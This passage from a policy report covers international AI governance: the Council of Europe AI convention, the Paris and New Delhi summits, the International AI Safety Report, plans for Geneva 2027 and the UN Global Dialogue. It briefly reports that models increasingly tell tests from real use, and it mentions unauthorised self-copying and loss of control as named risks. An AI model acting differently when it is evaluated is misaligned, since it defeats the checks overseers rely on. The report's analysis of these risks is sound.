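- *The state has chosen to apply the convention's obligations to companies, as Norway has.* It must have measures for managing the risk and must require testing before release where appropriate. The company has done the test. The convention sets no pass mark and does not forbid the release of a model that fails, though the state must have measures that "seek to ensure" that harmful effects are adequately addressed. It might satisfy this by requiring filters on dangerous questions.
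- *The state has chosen other appropriate measures, as Ukraine has.* It must still address the risk, but it has more freedom over the means and could start with voluntary guidance. Its existing duties under human rights law, including the duty to protect life, continue to apply.

In either case the state may ban the release under its own law, but the convention does not require it to. The convention does require each state to consider banning certain uses of AI, but only uses the state itself considers unacceptable. This duty does not cover a model's training or abilities.

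If someone later used the model to help cause an outbreak, the victims might have a claim to a remedy, within the limits of Article 14. Other parties could raise the matter at the Conference or try to negotiate, but no international body could recall the model or penalise the state.

The convention is binding on its parties, but it does not cover the most important decision in this case, whether to release the model. A government could thus keep every promise in the convention while the company released a model that had failed its own test. The companies' voluntary promises at Seoul are stricter here, at least on paper, because they include a point at which a company must stop.

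### Signatures and ratifications

The convention enters into force after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories and one ratification.

| Signatories | Signed in 2024 | Signed in 2025 | Signed in 2026 | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15) | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, San Marino, the UK | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine | Albania, Armenia, North Macedonia | None |
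| States outside Europe (5) | Israel, the United States | Canada, Japan, Uruguay | None | None |
| European Union | EU | | | 15 May 2026 |

No signatory outside Europe has ratified the convention. Six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text have not signed it: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. Among the Council's members, Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed either.

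The EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries, none of which has signed separately. It counts as one signatory and is not a member of the Council, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. Unless EU countries sign separately, those three must come from the fifteen countries in the table or the four non-EU members that have yet to sign. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts at the last required ratification. Even if the four ratifications had been completed at the end of October 2026, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

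The delay also keeps other states from joining. For now, only the Council's members, the EU and the states that took part in the negotiations may sign the convention, although Hoxtell describes it as open to any state. Article 31 allows the Council to invite others only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party agrees. Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea, among others, have shown interest in becoming observers of the Council's work on AI, but none of them can join the treaty yet.

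### Why ratification is slow

Ordinary procedure is part of the explanation. The UK, for example, must lay the treaty before Parliament first. The EU took twenty months from signature to ratification, although it already had a law that met the obligations. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, a report by the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. States that have to adapt their laws may need longer. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, it had not yet begun its legal analysis, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

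There may also be a political reason. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". He means that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments that sign gain a reputation for supporting human rights without having to change much at home. Ratification would hasten the point when the Conference of the Parties starts to interpret the text and examine what they have done.

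The same prospect could encourage other governments to ratify quickly. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, so the first governments to ratify will decide how closely the Conference examines its members. In November 2025, Hoxtell thought the convention would probably get enough ratifications to enter into force, but that the United States was highly unlikely to ratify it under President Trump.

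Although the treaty has not yet taken effect, the Council has worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, to develop HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights and democracy. A training session in June 2025 drew 100 participants from 30 countries. Any state may use the method without signing the convention, so more states may adopt it than accept the convention's legal duties.

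### Did the weaker text keep more states in?

The concessions brought signatures. American negotiators had insisted they could not sign a treaty that covered companies by default, and the United States signed on the first day. Canada, Japan and the UK, which had supported the American position, also signed. North Macedonia's justice minister praised the convention's flexibility in particular. A stricter text would probably have had fewer signatories.

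Despite the concessions, none of the four governments that asked for the weaker rule has yet ratified the treaty. The only party so far is the EU, which had wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and already regulates them under its own law. *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, argues that future UN negotiations on AI may fail to produce a binding treaty.

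It is too early to call the bargain a failure. The Council's cybercrime convention is still in use decades after its adoption, partly because its wording is general, and a later American government could ratify the AI treaty even though the current one has not. So far, though, the negotiators have given up much of the treaty's strength for the sake of states that are not yet bound by it. They did so even though the membership was far from universal. They needed terms that the United States and the EU could both accept, but they did not have to satisfy China, India or Russia.

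## Paris, February 2025: wider attendance and two refusals

France and India co-chaired the third summit in the series, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The United States refused to endorse the summit's text, even though it was voluntary. Five months earlier, in September 2024, the United States had signed the Council of Europe convention, which negotiators had weakened largely to secure its signature.

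### A longer guest list and a wider agenda

More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley Park. The Paris attendees included researchers, company executives and campaigners, so 100 governments were not necessarily represented. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* puts the number of countries besides Australia at "over 90".

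France organised the summit's work under five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the whole subject at Bletchley Park, became part of the theme of trust. Trade unionists warned that productivity gains could increase inequality. Participants also discussed AI's energy use for the first time in the summit series.

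To prepare for the summit, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months, according to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Its task was to find points of consensus and map what AI governance needed, from technical standards to public policy.

### The statement and who endorsed it

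The main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its endorsers affirmed six priorities:

- wider access to AI;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- innovation without excessive market concentration;
- good effects on work;
- environmental sustainability;
- closer international cooperation.

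They set no target or deadline for any of these, and limited the statement to civil uses of AI.

The statement is a political declaration. EU governments approved it in a written procedure on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), which announced the result, is headed "Approval of an NBI" (non-binding instrument).

Published counts of the endorsements differ. The official list of 11 February, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), includes 58 countries, among them China and India, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. Reuters reported the same day that the French presidency thought more countries might join. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives a final total of 63 endorsements, from 61 countries,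 the EU and the African Union Commission, so three more countries apparently joined.

An early version of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 entries in its list of signatories. Fifteen are organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. The list names Estonia twice and omits Cambodia.

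Most of the increase from 28 countries at Bletchley Park to the 58 on the official Paris list came from 21 EU countries that had taken part at Bletchley Park only through the EU. All 27 EU countries endorsed the Paris summit's statement in their own name. Outside the EU, the number rose from 22 to 31. Fifteen of these countries were new, including Kazakhstan, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa and Thailand. Six countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration were not on the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Seven African states endorsed the statement, up from three, but still no Caribbean or Pacific island state did.

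Each government decided for itself whether to endorse the statement, so no single state could block it. Governments could still press for changes beforehand, and the United States did, according to a Times article reposted by Storyfa.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

The evidence partly supports the common explanation that the United States refused because it objected to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", but it does not support the same explanation for the UK.

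The American government gave no official reason for its refusal, as Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* notes. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit came closest to giving one. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple a growing industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). He also said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, in a passage quoted in GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025).

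Vance also told governments not to buy cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying it would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. Listeners took him to mean China, whose vice premier was at the summit and offered to work with other countries on AI.

The Times article supports the popular explanation, since it reports that American officials wanted the language about inclusive and sustainable AI removed. But the language they opposed also included a promise to take account of "international frameworks", which is closer to Vance's complaint about regulation than "inclusive" or "sustainable" is.

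A British government spokesperson said that it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security" (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The spokesperson also said the UK had joined other agreements at the summit, including one on sustainability, so it is unlikely to have objected to the word "sustainable". The Law Gazette concluded that the UK and the US had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", and *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes their reasons as very different.

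The British explanation may be incomplete. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. The UK had also written the Bletchley Declaration, which offered no more practical clarity on global governance than the Paris statement.

The complaint about security is more convincing, because the new statement left out cybersecurity and biotechnology, which the Bletchley Declaration had covered. The British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name three days after the summit. A wish to stay close to Washington may also have influenced the decision. Ritchie and colleagues describe British policy as an attempt to steer between an American focus on growth and a European focus on safety. But the government did not mention the United States in its public explanation.

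The two governments also declined to endorse separate statements on AI at work and on human control of military systems, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### The complaint that France neglected safety

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and other safety advocates agreed. The Indian magazine Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* reported that participants had sidelined discussion of AI's risks. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed the declaration's reference to the integrity of information but found no concrete measures to protect it.

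The statement bears out much of this criticism. It does not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm or loss of human control. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks in time for this summit, but the statement contains none. Its endorsers "note" the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits, but do not comment on the companies that missed the deadline for their safety frameworks.

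The organisers answered that AI had other serious risks, and that safety was still on the agenda. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, said in her opening address that AI's "current trajectory is unsustainable", referring to its effect on the environment. According to DW, Macron said in his closing speech that he too wanted to cut red tape, but that regulation was necessary for people to trust AI. France had also set up a national institute for evaluating AI ten days before the summit.

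Pollution and unemployment are reasonable to count among the risks of AI, but concern about them does not explain why the governments abandoned work that ministers had begun in Seoul nine months earlier. The wider agenda gave countries that do not build frontier models more reason to come, but it left less time for the questions on which the Seoul ministers had been most specific.

### The International AI Safety Report

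The International AI Safety Report, the main scientific product of the summit series, appeared in its first full edition on 29 January 2025 to inform the Paris summit. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, took it on after the Bletchley Park summit and published an interim version before the Seoul summit.

Governments take part in the report through an advisory panel. For the first edition, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy states) each nominated a representative. The nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and the independent experts who write the report decide what goes into it. About 100 experts contributed to the first edition.

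The UK modelled the AI report on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report has no such step, so one government cannot hold up a finding it dislikes, but no government has formally accepted the findings either.

The report does not recommend policies. It may describe a risk, assess the evidence for it and explain how well a safeguard works, but it may not tell governments to require the safeguard. For example, it could report that filters stop some dangerous questions but not others, and each state would decide whether companies must install them. This restriction makes it easier for governments with opposing views on regulation to support the same report.

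The 2025 edition divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as job losses. It recorded that experts disagreed about how likely humans were to lose control of AI. Two shorter updates followed later in the year.

The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit, and drew on more evidence from actual models. Several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. The experts also found that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes test results less reliable.

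About 30 countries and international organisations, including the UK, China and the EU, backed the second edition. The United States had backed the first, but Bengio confirmed that it did not back the second. The United States therefore refused to back even a document that created no duties and recommended no rules.

### The money and what became of it

The largest sums at the summit were for investment in AI. Macron used the event to attract private money to France, and the European Commission announced its own investment plan. Current AI, a new foundation, was to pay for AI tools and data that anyone can use. France launched it with Chile, Finland, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia, and with support from charities and companies.

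| Announcement | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in France | More than €109 billion over several years | Mainly data centres, including €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield |
| InvestAI (European Commission) | €200 billion | AI investment across the EU, including €20 billion for four very large computing centres |
| Current AI | $400 million to start | Public-interest AI |

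These figures are pledges, and they partly overlap. A coalition of European companies had already promised about €150 billion of the Commission's total. Projects of this size also take years to build. The Emirati investors and their partners chose a site at Fouju, south-east of Paris, in May 2025, and planned to start construction in the second half of 2026 and open in 2028. The Commission invited expressions of interest in building its computing centres and had received 76 by June 2025, but these did not commit anyone to spend money.

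Some smaller projects needed less money and moved faster. The International Energy Agency announced at the summit that it would open an observatory on AI's electricity use on 10 April. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union started a Coalition for Sustainable AI with 11 countries and 37 companies. Participation in all of these projects is voluntary, and none limits what a developer may build.

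### The world AI organisation that France did not create

A year before the summit, it had seemed possible that France would attempt something much stricter. In March 2024, a commission appointed by the French government and co-chaired by Bouverot recommended a world AI organisation that would set binding standards for AI systems. It also proposed an international fund for public-interest AI, which Current AI resembles.

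Many others had proposed new organisations. Natorski cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. A detailed one from the same year as the French plan shows what binding standards might require. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes and develop its safeguards through the summits. Later it would monitor whether states followed them and try out inspections of data centres.

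Belfield also explained why states might accept this. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Under a separate agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards would be allowed to import them. The plan would build on existing chip export controls, so it would depend heavily on American support.

The Paris summit took up neither proposal, and its statement does not mention a new organisation with power over states or companies. The endorsers reaffirmed their commitment to two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel, and asked that existing efforts avoid duplication.

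France did not publicly explain why it had dropped the idea, but the obstacles were considerable. States would have had to negotiate and ratify a treaty to give such an organisation binding powers. The American government was hostile to new regulation, and Macron was calling on the EU to simplify its rules. France could still have started with willing governments, as the Council of Europe had. But the organisation would then have had authority over American developers only where they did business in its member states, and the EU's AI Act already gave European governments that power.

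## New Delhi, February 2026: about ninety endorsements and no obligations

India hosted the fourth summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first in the Global South, and it drew hundreds of thousands of participants and representatives of more than 100 countries, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). More governments endorsed its declaration than any earlier summit text. China, Russia and the United States all endorsed it, although the United States had refused to endorse the Paris summit's statement a year before. The declaration imposes no obligations and does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

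### Who endorsed the declaration

On 20 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 signatories (Perrigo, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, TIME, 2026). A day later he put the total at 86 countries and two international organisations (*India AI Impact Summit*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Some headlines gave the total as 88 countries, a figure that includes the two organisations.

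Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined the New Delhi Declaration by 24 February (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The latest list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Colombia seems to have joined last, since it is missing from the earlier list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18* (2026). The other 103 UN members have not endorsed the declaration.

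Of the 90 countries, 34 were on none of the official lists from the first three summits.

| Region | Countries new to the lists |
|---|---|
| Africa (8) | Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Mauritius, Mozambique, Seychelles, Tanzania |
| Asia and the Middle East (11) | Bangladesh, Bhutan, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal, Oman, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (10) | Bolivia, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago |
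| Europe (4) | Albania, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Russia |
| Pacific (1) | Fiji |

Cuba, Fiji and Trinidad and Tobago are the first Caribbean and Pacific island states on any of these lists. The number of African states rose from seven in Paris to twelve. The text imposes no obligations, which made it easier for opposing states to endorse. Russia and Ukraine both did, as did Iran, Israel and the United States.

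At least eight countries that had endorsed an earlier summit's text are missing from the New Delhi list, including Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye. So is the African Union Commission, which had endorsed the Paris statement. Pakistan, India's neighbour and rival, has never been on any summit's list. A missing name does not prove that a government objected, since several countries joined only after the summit had closed.

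Governments had settled the wording before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft dated 10 February that matches the final text almost word for word, with blanks for the countries' names. The later changes corrected the English. As at the Paris summit, no government had a veto.

### Seven themes and their initiatives

The declaration has seven themes, which it calls chakras. Each has at least one voluntary initiative attached.

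| Theme | What the governments support | Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to the resources needed to build and use AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wider use of AI, including open-source applications | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks" | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note |
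| Science | Better access to research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Access to knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging good practice |
| Human capital | Skills, retraining and public understanding of AI | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

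The third theme comes closest to the original purpose of the summit series. Its endorsers call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" a foundation for trust and economic benefit, and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". They add that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but do not say what those aspects are. At Bletchley Park governments had named biotechnology and loss of control, and at Seoul ministers had described a model that copies itself without permission. The only downside of AI that the New Delhi text describes is its growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources.

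"Security" is also narrower than "safety". It usually means protecting a system against attackers, whereas safety also covers harm a system causes without being attacked. "Robust" may cover some of that harm, but the declaration does not define the word.

In the preamble, governments promise to build a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". The charter on access includes a similar condition that it respect national laws. Both phrases protect a government's freedom to make its own rules without setting a minimum standard for them.

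The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, which is about two pages long. The endorsers "take note" of most of the initiatives, a diplomatic formula that acknowledges a document without approving it. The declaration contains no budget or deadline for the initiatives and no request to report on them, so governments have no agreed way to judge whether any of them has worked. Switzerland, the next host, has not obviously taken them up. Its government's strategic plan for the 2027 summit, published six months later, names none of them.

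### What the companies promised this time

The Indian government also announced a set of "frontier AI commitments" from companies. Perrigo found no overt mention in them of the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate government action on AI risks. The commitments include sharing data on how people use AI and testing AI systems in more languages and cultural settings. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that companies and governments would develop data and benchmarks together for under-represented languages, and would be free to choose their own tools and methods.

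The stated aim of the commitment to test in more languages is effectiveness, but such tests could also improve safety, because a filter that stops dangerous questions in English may miss them in another language. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the New Delhi commitments set no limit on severe risk. They also set no new deadline for the safety frameworks that several companies still owed.

### Why the United States endorsed this text

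The difference between the two declarations explains more than any change in American policy.

| Subject | Paris statement (2025) | New Delhi declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive" and "sustainable" | Both in the title | Neither word appears |
| Safety | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust" |
| Earlier promises by companies | Noted | Not mentioned |
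| International rules | A promise to take account of "international frameworks" | "Existing international and other initiatives" |
| United Nations | Support for the Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Not mentioned |
| Market concentration | A concern | Not mentioned |

The New Delhi text contains none of the language that American officials reportedly opposed in Paris, including the word "governance". This does not prove that India wrote it to suit Washington, since a shorter and vaguer text would also have suited most other governments.

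American officials did not soften their position in return. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, led the delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that Vice President Vance had used the previous summit to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (IANS, 2026) quotes him as adding that the administration had said so many times. He also argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people (*India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*).

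The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes Kratsios's message as rejecting global governance in order to pursue "real AI sovereignty", by which he meant "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He told governments that no country could realistically supply everything for itself, and that American companies would build the infrastructure and leave it with the buyer. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that his speech took into account that many governments wanted sovereign AI.

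Sovereignty is a convenient word for a declaration because governments can interpret it differently. It may mean freedom from foreign rules or having a national AI model, and in Kratsios's version a country could become sovereign by buying American equipment. A government worried about dependence on the United States could therefore endorse the same sentence as the United States.

The UK also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which casts more doubt on its explanation for refusing the Paris statement. The New Delhi text has even less on global governance and does not mention national security, though it gives security its own theme.

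### China's thin presence

China's endorsement was less surprising, since it had endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement. But China was "all but absent" from the New Delhi summit, according to Perrigo. A Chinese vice premier had attended the Paris summit. Perrigo describes China as India's strategic adversary, while *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* calls relations between the two countries contentious but warming. The summit also fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, China's biggest holiday.

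The holiday may be enough to explain this, although India, as host, set the dates. Either way, the endorsement is weak evidence of cooperation between China and the other AI powers, because a government can endorse a finished text without sending anyone who could discuss what should follow.

### Access for most countries, or a trade fair

The Indian government regards the declaration as a success for the countries that earlier summits had neglected. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, presents it as an advance for "AI for All", based on equity and access. Posters around Delhi gave India's meaning of AI as "all inclusive", a term that does not appear in the declaration.

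There is a good case for India's priorities. A country without a frontier developer has no model to apply a safety threshold to. Its more immediate questions are whether its people are online, whether AI works in their languages and who can afford the computing power. Brookings reports that many panellists in New Delhi accepted that most countries could not build large models and wanted to focus on specific national needs. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, welcomed the summit's slogan, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". She told TIME that no credible summit in the West would have adopted it.

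The list of endorsements supports this reading too, since 30 of the 34 new countries are in the Global South. But the promises of access are as weak as those on security, because nobody committed to supplying a specific amount of computing power or to paying for it.

Critics saw the event as mainly about business. Perrigo wrote that, like the Paris summit, it was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for the host as a place for diplomacy. Companies announced deals throughout the week. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) puts the pledges at more than $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for advanced technology companies. India also set a Guinness World Record when 250,946 people took a pledge on responsible AI within 24 hours. The organisers expelled one Indian university from the exhibition for presenting a Chinese robot dog as an Indian invention.

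Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told TIME she was still waiting for discussions on lost jobs and the effect on artists. Job losses are a particular concern for India because AI coding tools could replace part of its large technology workforce.

Some of the gravest warnings of the week came from AI company executives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the world might be only a couple of years from early forms of superintelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities across all fields, could arrive within five years. The governments did not respond to either claim in their text.

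Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, doubts that a wide forum could respond. He told TIME that the United States and, to a lesser extent, China build almost all frontier systems, so nothing forces them to coordinate with the rest of the world. His argument is persuasive for rules on how companies train their models, but less so for rules on how they sell them, because the same executives had come to New Delhi for Indian customers. A government with a large market can set conditions on entering it, as the EU does. The New Delhi declaration contains no attempt to use that power jointly.

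India's reading and the critics' can both be true. Each summit's host chooses the agenda and bears much of the cost, so it has a reason to advertise itself. In *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Swiss communications and foreign ministries (UVEK and EDA), officials observe that France had used its summit to present itself as a technology centre. They wanted Switzerland to do the same.

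### Geneva in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028

President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland would host the next summit (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It will be held on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva (BAKOM, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). UVEK and EDA explain that the series has no formal procedure for choosing a host. The previous, current and next hosts consult one another informally, and Switzerland had been telling the others of its interest since Bletchley Park.

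The ministries' first aim was to display Swiss strength in AI. They also hoped that Switzerland could act as a bridge between rival powers and encourage its own firms to use AI, and they wanted to defend Geneva's place as a centre of diplomacy. They feared that the UN would move its digital policy work to New York, and that Gulf states would attract international organisations to their cities.

In August 2026 the Swiss government adopted the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the 2027 Geneva summit, according to *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second restores the word "safe", which the New Delhi text had dropped. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, coordinates the preparations as the government's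 delegate, and UVEK leads the work within the administration.

The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The Swiss ministries UVEK and EDA estimate that the UK spent about 43 million francs at Bletchley Park and that France spent 13 million euros, excluding security. To save money, Switzerland will invite mainly ministers, because heads of state would add several million francs for protection and protocol. The ministries accepted that leaders would attract more attention. Companies, foundations, universities and cantons are helping to pay, and the government says sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results.

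Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, wants the summit to produce a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later (Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026)). He favours as little regulation as possible and would let companies set many of the standards. cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) reports that his main aim is to make Switzerland attractive to AI companies, and his second is to advance international cooperation.

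Others in Switzerland expect more. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a report on consultations before the summit, found clear frustration with meetings that produce principles that are not carried out. Members of all six groups in the lower house of parliament have asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and to seek verifiable results (Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*).

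One of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, describes in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* what this could mean. He wants an international basis for handling extreme risks, comparable to those for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. He also proposes that a Swiss institute test AI models independently, because developers still largely test their own. According to Andrey, the government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept the motion. Acceptance would commit Switzerland to a more ambitious summit, but it would not oblige the other participants to agree to a stricter text.

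Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the negotiations on the Council of Europe convention, does not expect one treaty or institution to be enough. In *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026), he compares AI to engines, which governments regulate through thousands of technical, legal and social rules. Aircraft need closely matching rules everywhere because they cross borders, while cars can follow more local ones. He wants Geneva to build on existing forums and look for gaps between them. The comparison does not settle whether a frontier model, which anyone with an internet connection may be able to use from abroad, is more like an aircraft or a car.

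Neither the government's plan nor the summit's official page provides for a permanent secretariat. The United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028, and Rösti's plan for a declaration that grows each year will work only if that country agrees to it. Past hosts have not always continued their predecessors' work. Neither France nor India took forward the Seoul ministers' work on risk thresholds.

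## The UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel: a forum open to every state

More than half of the UN's 193 members did not endorse the New Delhi declaration, and the summit series has no formal membership entitling them to a place. Every UN member has the right to take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. The governments did not agree on a text, because the resolution that created the Dialogue did not ask them to.

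### The 118 countries in none of the earlier initiatives

The Dialogue responds to a complaint that many states have had no part in international AI initiatives. In October 2023, the UN formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, made up of experts. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), counted the states that were party to seven initiatives outside the UN: the OECD AI principles, the G20 AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none.

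| UN regional group | Members | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The choice of initiatives partly explains the result. Only the seven G7 members were party to every initiative, because one initiative was the G7's own statement, which no other country could join. The experts also left out UN texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Their figure therefore shows how few states had joined the smaller groups, but many of the 118 had taken a position on AI elsewhere.

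The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI objected to this as unfair. It also argued that rules must be global, or companies and governments will compete by lowering their standards on safety and rights. It recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both under the UN.

### What the Dialogue may discuss

Governments accepted both ideas in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted as an annex to its Pact for the Future. The Compact is a set of political commitments on digital technology, not a treaty. It left the details open, and diplomats from Spain and Costa Rica led negotiations on them in 2025. The Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives both bodies less to do than the experts had proposed.

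| | Advisory body's proposal | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings of the Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| AI incidents | States voluntarily report serious ones | No provision |
| Panel's reports | An annual report, quarterly digests, and extra reports when new risks emerge | One annual summary report, with thematic briefs as the panel sees fit |

The resolution lists seven topics for the Dialogue:

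- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- gaps in countries' capacity to build and use AI;
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
- the compatibility of different approaches to governance;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

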